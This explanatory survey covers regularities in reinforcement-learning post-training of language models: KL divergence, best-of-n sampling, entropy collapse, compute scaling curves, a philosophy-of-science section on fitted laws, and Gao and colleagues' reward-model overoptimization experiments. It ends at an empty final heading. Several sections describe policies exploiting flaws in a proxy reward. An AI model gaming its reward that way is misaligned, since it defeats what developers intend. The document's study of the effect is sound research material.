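# Empirical regularities in reinforcement-learning post-training of language models

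## Reinforcement-learning post-training and what is measured in it

Reinforcement-learning post-training is a late stage of training a large language model. The model produces responses to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Since 2022, several research groups have tracked the reward, how far the model has moved from its starting point, the randomness of its outputs, and the amount of computation used during this training. These quantities form simple curves when plotted against one another, and some of the curves are regular enough that researchers fit an equation to the early part of a run and forecast the rest.

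### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Pre-training sets these parameters by having the model predict text in very large collections of documents. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, classify this as self-supervised learning because the text itself supplies the right answers, without human labeling.

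A language model that has only been pre-trained continues documents rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with loosely related sentences and stray web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

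Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but switches the data to prompts paired with good responses. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, was fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 such examples. Reinforcement learning usually starts from the fine-tuned model, which is then called the *initial policy*. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here an action is a whole response.

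One pass of the training loop goes as follows. Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. The policy samples four responses, and their final answers are 77, 75, 58 and 79. A checker scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average score is 0.25, so the correct response did 0.75 better than average and each wrong one 0.25 worse. These differences are the *advantages*: an advantage measures how much better a response did than the policy's typical response to the same prompt. The algorithm then changes the parameters θ according to

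change in θ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest, and A is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response likelier and a negative one makes it less likely. The next pass samples from the changed policy.

Subtracting an average reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected direction. It also means that when all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning.

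Two algorithms recur in the experiments. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates advantages with a second trained network and stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value when the responses were sampled. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek, drops the second network. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example, this division turns the differences 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.73 and −0.58.

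Real runs repeat this loop thousands of times. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses to each of 48 prompts per batch in their standard setup for mathematics, and made repeated passes through about 53,000 problems. Their longest run took 7,400 steps.

### Two sources of reward

In the prime-number example a few lines of code can do the scoring. Nobody can write such code for the clarity of an explanation of opportunity cost, and the older form of reinforcement-learning post-training deals with tasks of that kind. People compare responses, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe the usual procedure: annotators rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, the rankings break down into pairs, and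 the reward model learns to give each response a number r such that

probability that y₁ beats y₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

A response that scores one point higher than another on r has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The policy is then trained to increase r.

This score is a *proxy reward*, a learned and imperfect stand-in for the *true reward*, the quality that people care about. A policy can raise its proxy reward by finding responses that the reward model overrates. *Overoptimization* occurs when raising the proxy reward further lowers the true reward. The common precaution is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's distance from the initial policy.

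The newer setting uses *verifiable rewards*. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the submitted code through unit tests, and usually gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. DeepSeek used this method to train R1, which made it popular in early 2025. According to Lambert, models in these domains are robust to overoptimization, and many projects have switched off the distance penalty. A checker still cannot detect errors it does not test for, so a muddled derivation that happens to reach the correct answer also gets a 1.

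The curves come from different settings. The fall in true reward was found in training with learned reward models, whose scores can differ from the true reward. The regularities involving randomness and computing power come mainly from training with verifiable rewards on mathematics and code. Whether a curve found in one setting also holds in the other has to be tested.

### Distance from the initial policy

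The standard measure of how far training has moved a policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_init) = average of log [π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)],

where the average runs over responses y sampled from the trained policy π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the initial one seldom gave.

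For small changes in a policy, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the divergence. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, which the initial policy gives equally often. If training shifts the split to 60/40, the KL divergence from the initial policy is 0.020 nats, and if it shifts the split to 70/30, the divergence is 0.082 nats. For this reason, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) expresses its equations in terms of the square root, d = √KL, which is 0.14 for the first shift and 0.29 for the second.

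Responses run to hundreds of tokens, and the shift at each token adds to the total. If the trained policy differs from the initial one by an average of 0.02 nats per token, the difference over 300 tokens is 6 nats. A typical response from the trained policy is then about 400 times more likely under that policy than under the initial one, since exp(6) ≈ 403.

### Best-of-n sampling

There is a way to optimize against a reward model without training the policy at all. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n responses from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The selected responses follow a distribution of their own, which drifts away from the initial policy as n grows, and researchers have long computed the drift from a formula:

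KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation uses each response's rank u, the fraction of the initial policy's output that scores below it. For a single random draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence between that density and the uniform density is the integral of n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) from 0 to 1, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) evaluates to the expression above.

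The formula gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 11.00 − 1.00 = 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Sixty times as much sampling adds only about four nats, so best-of-n needs very many samples to move far from the initial policy.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound on the divergence for any n and any prompt, but not always its exact value. Their counterexample to equality is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has the higher reward. Best-of-n can at most select the better output every time, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing. Similarly, with a pass-or-fail checker, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/p) if the initial policy passes with probability p and ties are broken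 at random.

The integral is inaccurate here because it treats ranks as continuous, as though the model never produced the same response twice. The formula is nearly exact when repeats are rare. Beirami and colleagues showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely response. This bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if δ is below about 5 in a billion at n = 1,000, or about 1 in 700 billion at n = 60,000. One-word factual answers cannot meet these limits, but long open-ended responses easily can, since a hundred tokens with probability 1/2 each already have a joint probability near 10⁻³⁰.

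This matters for the reward curves because Gao and colleagues calculated their best-of-n distances from the formula rather than estimating them from samples. The distances they report are therefore upper bounds. Their prompts covered a broad range of instructions, and the bounds are probably close to the true distances for prompts that invite long answers and too high for prompts with short ones. The excess can only grow with n.

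### Entropy, pass rate and compute

*Policy entropy* measures how undecided the model is about its next token. For a next-token distribution p over a vocabulary of tokens v,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

With a vocabulary of four words, the entropy is log 4 = 1.39 nats if each word has probability 0.25, and 0.17 nats if one word has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. The exponential of the entropy can be read as an effective number of options, which is exp(1.39) = 4 in the first case and exp(0.17) ≈ 1.2 in the second.

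Researchers average entropy over a response's tokens to get a single figure for the response, as in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), and average over many responses to get a figure for the policy. The average doesn't show how entropy is distributed across tokens. A response with nine fully determined tokens and one choice among four equally likely words averages 0.14 nats per token, about the same as a response with slight uncertainty at every token. During training with verifiable rewards, the average often drops steeply and ends up very low, which *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) and other work call *entropy collapse*.

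Entropy measures how spread out the current policy is, while KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. They are easy to confuse because training often lowers entropy while raising KL divergence, but KL divergence can also rise while entropy stays the same. Suppose the lopsided distribution moves its 0.97 probability from the first word to the second. The entropy stays at 0.17 nats, yet the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is 4.4 nats.

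*Pass rate* is the average share of sampled responses that the checker marks correct. If a model answers one problem correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, a second in 8 of 16 and a third in none, its pass rate over the three is 0.5. Khatri and colleagues measured it every 100 training steps, with 16 responses to each of 1,000 problems held out from training. On a fixed set of problems, 16,000 independent responses give a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points, small enough to show the shape of the pass-rate curve. This pass rate measures something narrower than general mathematical ability, because the held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems.

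*Training compute* is the amount of computation a run has used. Studies of reinforcement learning often measure it in GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run. For example, 200 processors running for four weeks use 134,400 GPU-hours. The unit is convenient but rough, because a newer chip does more arithmetic in an hour than an older one, and idle time counts in full. Better scheduling can therefore shift a curve plotted against GPU-hours even when the model learns the same amount from each response.

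Lambert estimates that the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pre-train its base model. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their study, including 100,000 for a single run. A curve that predicts the end of a run from its beginning is useful at this scale.

### The three regularities

**True reward against KL divergence.** In experiments where a second, fixed reward model supplied the true reward, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning first raises the true reward and then lowers it as the policy moves away from its starting point, with α and β as fitted constants:

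R(d) = d (α − β log d), where d = √KL.

**Reward against policy entropy.** From records of ordinary training runs, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) derives a curve on which task performance climbs as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy, with a and b as fitted constants:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

**Pass rate against compute.** In long runs with verifiable rewards, Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate on held-out problems rises from its initial value R0 and levels off at a ceiling A, with an exponent B that sets the steepness and a midpoint Cmid at which half the gain has arrived:

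R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

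## What separates a curve fit from a theory

The equations for reward against KL divergence, reward against entropy, and pass rate against compute all contain constants that researchers adjusted to match their measurements. Several different equations can usually fit the same smooth set of points, so a close fit is weak evidence of anything beyond the runs that were measured. Philosophers of science have long argued over what more an equation needs before it explains something.

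### Laws that describe and laws that explain

A *phenomenological* law summarises how measured quantities vary together without explaining why. In Hooke's law, for example, the force needed to stretch a spring grows in proportion to the stretch. A *fundamental* law, such as Newton's law of gravitation, belongs to a theory from which many such summaries should follow. Most philosophers took it for granted that fundamental laws describe the world truly and provide the explanations.

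In *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, Nancy Cartwright (1983) argued that fundamental laws can't both describe the facts and explain them. They are false as descriptions, and "amended to be true, they lose their fundamental explanatory force" (quoted in *Nature, the Artful Modeler*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the total force on a body only when no other force acts on it, so electrically charged particles don't move as the law alone implies. Adding the condition "when nothing else acts" limits the law to situations that hardly ever occur. Phenomenological laws, however, can be true of the case at hand. For Cartwright, explaining one means constructing a model from which it follows, even if the model is inconsistent with the wider theory it borrows from.

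If she is right, it is not a flaw for a training curve to be phenomenological. Deriving the curve from an idealised model adds little evidence that it is accurate, because the measurements already showed that and the idealisations are false. A derivation is more useful for what it implies about systems nobody has measured yet.

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, James Woodward (2000) argues that a generalization explains only if it would still hold when something outside the system changes one of its variables. He calls this property *invariance* and uses it as the test instead of asking whether the generalization is a law. He contrasts a barometer with a gas. A falling barometer precedes a storm because low air pressure causes both. Forcing the needle down does not produce a storm, so the correlation does not explain storms, however well it forecasts them. Heating a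 gas in a rigid container, by contrast, raises the pressure by the amount given by the ideal gas law, PV = nRT.

A manipulation counts as an intervention in Woodward's sense only if it affects the outcome solely through the variable in question and is not correlated with the outcome's other causes. A drug trial fails the first condition if the patients learn who received the drug, because hope may speed recovery independently of the drug. Invariance comes in degrees, so a generalization can break down outside some range and still explain what happens within it.

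Woodward therefore defends phenomenological laws, since the gas law meets his standard without mentioning molecules. Michael Rescorla defended a similar view for psychology in 2018. Other philosophers tie explanation to mechanisms. Siegel and Craver defend that position against Woodward and Rescorla in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, but they concede that "phenomenological law" has several meanings and that, on a mechanistic theory, some of the laws called phenomenological are explanatory and others are not.

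### Four tests

Since the philosophers do not agree on one standard, it seems better to test a fitted curve in four separate ways.

A curve passes the test of *prediction* if it forecasts points left out of the fit. Harbour authorities fit a sum of waves to past sea levels and use it to predict next year's tides accurately enough for ships to rely on. But the wave heights fitted for one harbour don't predict the tides at another.

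*Transfer* requires the coefficients to carry over to new systems or to vary in a known way. Hooke's constant k differs between wires, but for a straight wire k = EA/L, where A is the cross-section, L is the length and E is the material's stiffness, which engineers can look up. A steel wire one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section needs about 200 newtons of force per millimetre of stretch. An engineer can calculate, without testing it, that a two-metre wire of the same steel and cross-section needs about 100 newtons per millimetre.

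Woodward's criterion is *invariance*, which means that the relation still holds when someone changes one of its variables. Records of ordinary training runs cannot show whether a relation is invariant, because two quantities that change together during a run may both depend on a third, as a barometer reading and a storm both depend on air pressure. Experiments can mislead too, because changing one training setting often alters several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused the result.

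*Derivation* requires the curve to follow from a mechanism whose assumptions someone can check separately. For example, in 1860 James Clerk Maxwell assumed that a gas consists of small colliding particles, which yields the gas law. The same assumption implies that a gas's viscosity does not depend on its density. Maxwell found this hard to believe, but he measured the viscosity with his wife Katherine's help and reported in 1866 that the prediction was correct. Without such a check, a derivation is weak evidence for the mechanism, because a theorist who knows the target curve can choose assumptions that produce it.

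### How the tests come apart in physics

Planck's radiation formula passed the test of prediction before it had a derivation. In 1900 Max Planck was trying to describe the radiation that a hot body emits. Wilhelm Wien's formula fitted the data at short wavelengths, but new measurements at long wavelengths contradicted it. Planck worked with the entropy S of an oscillator with energy U (entropy in the thermodynamic sense). Wien's formula implies that d²S/dU² is proportional to −1/U, and the long-wavelength data implied −1/U². Planck wrote down a simple expression that approaches the first form at low energy and the second at high energy:

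d²S/dU² = −α / (U(β + U)).

Combined with the thermodynamic relation dS/dU = 1/T, this integrates to

U = β / (exp(β/αT) − 1).

The formula Planck presented in October agreed with the measurements at all wavelengths, but it was still an interpolation. By mid-December he had derived it by assuming that oscillators hold energy only in multiples of hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant. This assumption could have been a device for getting the right answer, but in 1916 Robert Millikan measured the energy of electrons that light knocks out of metal and obtained the same value of h to within 1%.

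The Titius–Bode rule also predicted well, for a time. In 1766 Johann Titius noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun roughly follow 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, in units of the Earth's distance. (Mercury, at 0.4, needs the second term left out.)

| Body | n | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
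| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

The Titius-Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, matched Uranus to within about 2%, and astronomers then found Ceres between Mars and Jupiter, where the rule had implied a missing planet. For Neptune, the rule was off by 29%. No known mechanism explained the pattern, so nobody had grounds for saying in advance how far out it would hold.

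The gas laws went without an accepted mechanism for nearly two centuries. Robert Boyle reported in 1662 that the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, but kinetic theory won acceptance only after the work of Rudolf Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell around 1860. By then chemists and engineers had used the gas laws for generations. The laws held when people compressed or heated a gas, and the same constant R worked for every dilute gas, so they had passed every test except derivation from a mechanism. Kinetic theory also showed where they should fail. It yields PV = nRT by treating molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is a poor approximation when they are crowded. For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre vessel at 300 kelvin, the formula predicts a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres, but the real pressure is about 22.

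### Two curves through the same points

When the evidence is compatible with several conflicting hypotheses, philosophers speak of *underdetermination*. Curve fitting provides simple examples. Here are two invented curves for a pass rate R against compute C in GPU-hours, one of which levels off at 0.8 while the other never stops rising:

saturating: R = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + (1000/C)^0.5)

logarithmic: R = 0.5 + 0.075 ln(C/1000)

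| GPU-hours | Saturating | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4,000 | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| 16,000 | 68.0% | 70.8% |
| 100,000 | 74.5% | 84.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 78.2% | 101.8% |

Between 250 and 4,000 GPU-hours, the curves never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points, which is about the sampling error of a pass rate measured from 16,000 responses. Data from a run stopped at 4,000 hours would therefore give no good reason to prefer either curve, yet their forecasts for 100,000 hours differ by ten points. One measurement at 16,000 hours would distinguish them better than many repeated measurements between 250 and 4,000 hours.

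A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the logarithmic curve must eventually fail. This limit does not establish 80% as the ceiling, because other saturating curves would fit the early points about as well.

### The precedent of pre-training

Researchers met these problems earlier in pre-training. *Neural scaling laws* are equations in which a model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls as a power of model size, data or compute. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, credit Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) with the most widely used form:

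L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants.

Developers want such a formula because they have to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. Minimising L for a fixed C gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)),

so if α and β are equal, model size and data should both grow as the square root of compute.

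Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Hoffmann's group at DeepMind both fitted smooth curves to many training runs, but they got different rules for how the best model size grows with compute, C. The OpenAI group found in 2020 that it grows as C^0.73, while the DeepMind group put the exponent near 0.5. If compute increases a thousandfold, the best model is about 155 times larger under the OpenAI rule and about 32 times larger under the DeepMind rule.

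Hoffmann's group traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan's group had used one schedule for all run lengths and read off losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short training runs look worse than they are. In Woodward's terms, the manipulation changed another cause of the loss along with the amount of data. Hoffmann's group then tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

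Nobody has settled why the loss follows a power law. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) attributes the power law to the data. The variation in realistic datasets is spread over many directions whose strength declines as a power law, and a network learns these directions progressively. Synthetic data in which the strength declines differently produce different scaling. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports scaling laws in transformers trained to predict random walks on graphs, where the data correlations had no power-law structure. Such structure therefore can't be a general requirement for scaling laws, though it may still matter for natural text.

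The exponents are no better understood. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, acknowledge that no framework can robustly predict them in advance across realistic settings. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that even the power-law form may be an artifact of overly constrained fits. Pre-training laws have thus done well at prediction, and fairly well at invariance, since the experimenters set N and D themselves, but much worse at transfer and derivation.

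### Forecasting without a formula

Loss is easier to forecast than accuracy on a particular task, which may rise steadily, level off or even fall as a model grows. Researchers commonly fit a separate S-shaped logistic curve for each task to convert average loss into accuracy. Hu and colleagues replaced the curve with NeuNeu, a neural network with 19.5 million parameters and no prescribed formula. They trained it on records of 144 pre-training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with accuracies on 66 tasks.

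For a new run, NeuNeu received the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the language model assigned to individual tokens of a validation text. Its forecasts of the remaining accuracies had a mean absolute error of 1.99%. The logistic curves had an error of 3.56%, although they were given the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. NeuNeu picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. The logistic curves' error was about four times as large on model families unlike those in the training records as on familiar ones.

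The comparison favours the network in one respect, because it used the early accuracies of the run it was forecasting and the logistic curves did not. A version of the network without loss information still achieved about 90% of the improvement using accuracies alone. The gain could therefore come from the extra history as well as from not assuming a fixed functional form. The extra history alone was probably not enough, because LC-PFN, an older network for extrapolating learning curves in general, used the same early accuracies and did only about as well as the logistic curves.

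A model can predict well without a law. NeuNeu, for example, is a neural network with no exponent or ceiling to compare between systems and no stated mechanism to check. However, Hu and colleagues suggest that studying what the network has learned could lead to better formulas.

### The dispute over a macroscopic theory

Kinetic theory connects a few bulk quantities of a gas to the motion of its molecules. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning can have a similar theory.

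Simon and colleagues make the fullest case that deep learning can have a theory like those in physics, which they call *learning mechanics*. Physicists had to infer their equations of motion from observation, whereas in deep learning the programmer writes them down and can record every weight and gradient. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay by a researcher in the area, concludes that the fundamental laws of deep learning are already known. The difficulty is deriving the behaviour of billions of interacting parameters from them. Physicists often simplify such problems by treating a system as infinitely large. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) survey progress in applying this and related methods to neural networks, and favour tractable limits with explicit ranges of validity. Simon and colleagues also point out that Boyle's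 and Planck's laws began as empirical regularities.

Theorists have derived much of one regularity in deep learning that was first found empirically. When plain gradient descent trains a network on its full dataset with step size η, the sharpness of the loss surface (its largest curvature, λ) tends to rise and then hover near 2/η. In a simple valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the steps overshoot by more and more once λ exceeds 2/η. Real training does not diverge at that point because the oscillations push the parameters toward flatter regions. The equations that describe this effect closely match measured trajectories, but the initial rise in sharpness still has no quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

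The sceptics mostly accept that there will be some theory but doubt that it will achieve much. *Quick paper review*, a response to Simon and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objects that learning mechanics has mainly explained facts that were already known. The review grants it one practical success, the rules for carrying settings such as the learning rate from small models to large ones, but argues that engineers could have found these rules by experiment or from toy models. Even a complete learning mechanics would also not explain which algorithms a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues agree and leave this to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks.

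Past failures give the sceptics another reason for caution. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes how theorists once hoped to explain why networks perform well on new data by showing that they learn simple functions. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on random labels, and one reached 95.2% accuracy on its training images. The same kind of network, trained in the same way on true labels, does well on new images. A measure of simplicity that does not depend on the data therefore cannot explain why networks perform well on new data.

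In the comments, the essay's author compares deep learning with the physics of the Sun before the Second World War. Scaling laws resemble the statistical relations astronomers had found between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars. But astronomers also knew what the Sun consists of and how it generates energy, and deep learning has only a rudimentary equivalent of that knowledge. The author later became slightly more optimistic after reading further work on mean-field theory, which describes a large population of neurons as a whole instead of tracking each one.

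Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a theory. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* sorts explanations by, among other things, their level of organization and how widely they generalize, and an account of aggregate curves differs in both respects from an account of one network's algorithms. Some of the disagreement is also factual. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* proposes predicting a scaling exponent from first principles as a test, because the exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together. Success would also largely answer the complaint that the theory explains only what people already knew.

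Most of the argument concerns training on a fixed dataset, and Simon and colleagues leave open whether solvable models can be usefully applied to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the training responses change with every policy update, so an explanation that traces a curve to the statistics of a fixed dataset, as some explanations of pre-training do, would need substantial changes to apply.

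## Experiments with a synthetic true reward: reward against KL divergence

The curve of true reward against KL divergence is the oldest of the three regularities. A policy trained against an imperfect reward model eventually gets worse, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to predict when. Measuring true reward with human judges would have been very expensive. A win rate estimated from 2,500 human comparisons has a standard error of one percentage point, so measuring one curve at ten KL divergences with that precision would take 25,000 comparisons, and many curves are needed to find out how the curve changes with the reward model.

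### A model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues therefore defined the true reward as the score given by a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. Papers in this area call this model the *gold* reward model.

Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 comparisons. For each one, a policy wrote two responses to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the response with the higher score always counted as preferred. They trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of the comparisons and held out 10,000 to test how well the proxies predicted the labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold model. They left two even smaller proxies, which did little better than guessing, out of the analysis.

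Each proxy then supplied the reward for a supervised fine-tuned policy with 1.2 billion parameters. Some runs trained this policy with PPO, mostly without a penalty on KL divergence from the initial policy. Others left the policy unchanged and used best-of-n sampling. The gold model also scored the responses, but only the proxy's scores influenced the optimization. Gold scores are in units of their own standard deviation, with the initial policy's average set to zero.

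One prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", gives an example of proxy error. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 both picked the same answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The proxy score never falls as n grows, but the gold score for a single prompt rises and falls, and only averaging over many prompts gives a smooth curve.

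### The two formulas and their peaks

With d = √KL, the average gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α determines how fast the true reward rises, and β determines how strongly that rise slows and reverses. Gao and colleagues found both forms by trying different equations on their measured curves.

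Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and has height α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and has height β exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e ≈ 2.7 times the distance and about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

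The following table uses invented coefficients: α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL (nats) | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 10 | 100 | – | 1.39 |
| 20.1 | 403 | – | 0 |

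In this example, best-of-n loses all its gain at a KL divergence of 25 nats. Reaching that divergence would take about 200 billion responses per prompt by the usual formula, so an experiment can show only the beginning of the decline. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Its reward is also nearly flat around the peak, staying within 6% of the maximum between 25 and 100 nats.

Both equations belong to the family R = d (α − βd^γ). Best-of-n is the case γ = 1. The reinforcement-learning form is the limit as γ approaches zero, with suitably adjusted constants, because (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d. When Gao and colleagues fitted the whole family to the PPO runs, the best fits had small values of γ. They preferred the logarithm because it has one fewer constant.

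### What the formulas predicted

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the form predicted the new points well. The extension is smaller than the sample sizes suggest, since d grows only from about 2.4 to 3.2, but curves that start out similar can diverge over that range.

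The evidence for the reinforcement-learning form is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the low-KL part of their runs, and the extrapolated curve matched the rest well. However, they had chosen the logarithm after looking at complete runs. This shows that early data can determine the two constants once the right form is known, but not whether anyone could have picked the form in advance.

For best-of-n, the constants α and β both vary approximately linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α is the same for all proxy sizes, while β falls smoothly as the proxy grows. With a larger proxy, the true reward therefore rises about as fast at first but starts to fall at a larger KL divergence. Gao and colleagues could also use these trends to predict the highest true reward attainable with a proxy of a given size.

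The position of the reinforcement-learning peak is hard to predict accurately, because it depends exponentially on α/β. If β falls by a tenth in the example, from 0.20 to 0.18, the peak moves from 55 to 106 nats. The same proportional change in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 6.3 to 7.7 nats. The height of the reinforcement-learning peak is less sensitive than its position, rising by about a quarter. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting how much true reward is available than for predicting exactly when to stop, though the curve is flat near its peak, so stopping at the wrong point loses fairly little true reward.

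### What did not fit

The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the starting point. Its slope contains the term −β log d, which grows without limit as d approaches zero, but a proved bound says that for well-behaved reward distributions the gain is at most proportional to d. In the example, the slope is 0.4 at d = 1 and only 1.3 at d = 0.01, so the error hardly matters once the policy has moved an appreciable distance. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the initial slope finite, but the extrapolations became substantially worse.

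The proxy scores were harder to describe with a formula than the gold scores. They grow almost in proportion to d, but a straight line did not fit the best-of-n data well, and curves fitted at low KL systematically underestimated the proxy scores at higher KL. A reliable formula for the proxy scores would be easier to use than one for the gold scores, because in ordinary training a developer can see the proxy score and the KL divergence but has no gold score.

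The amount of training data had a less regular effect than the size of the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. A proxy that guesses has a validation loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, and a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Additional training steps therefore did not make up for a lack of new comparisons. Above the threshold, more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β did not follow clean trends. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later found that the peak itself does follow one, growing as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

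### Policy size and the KL penalty

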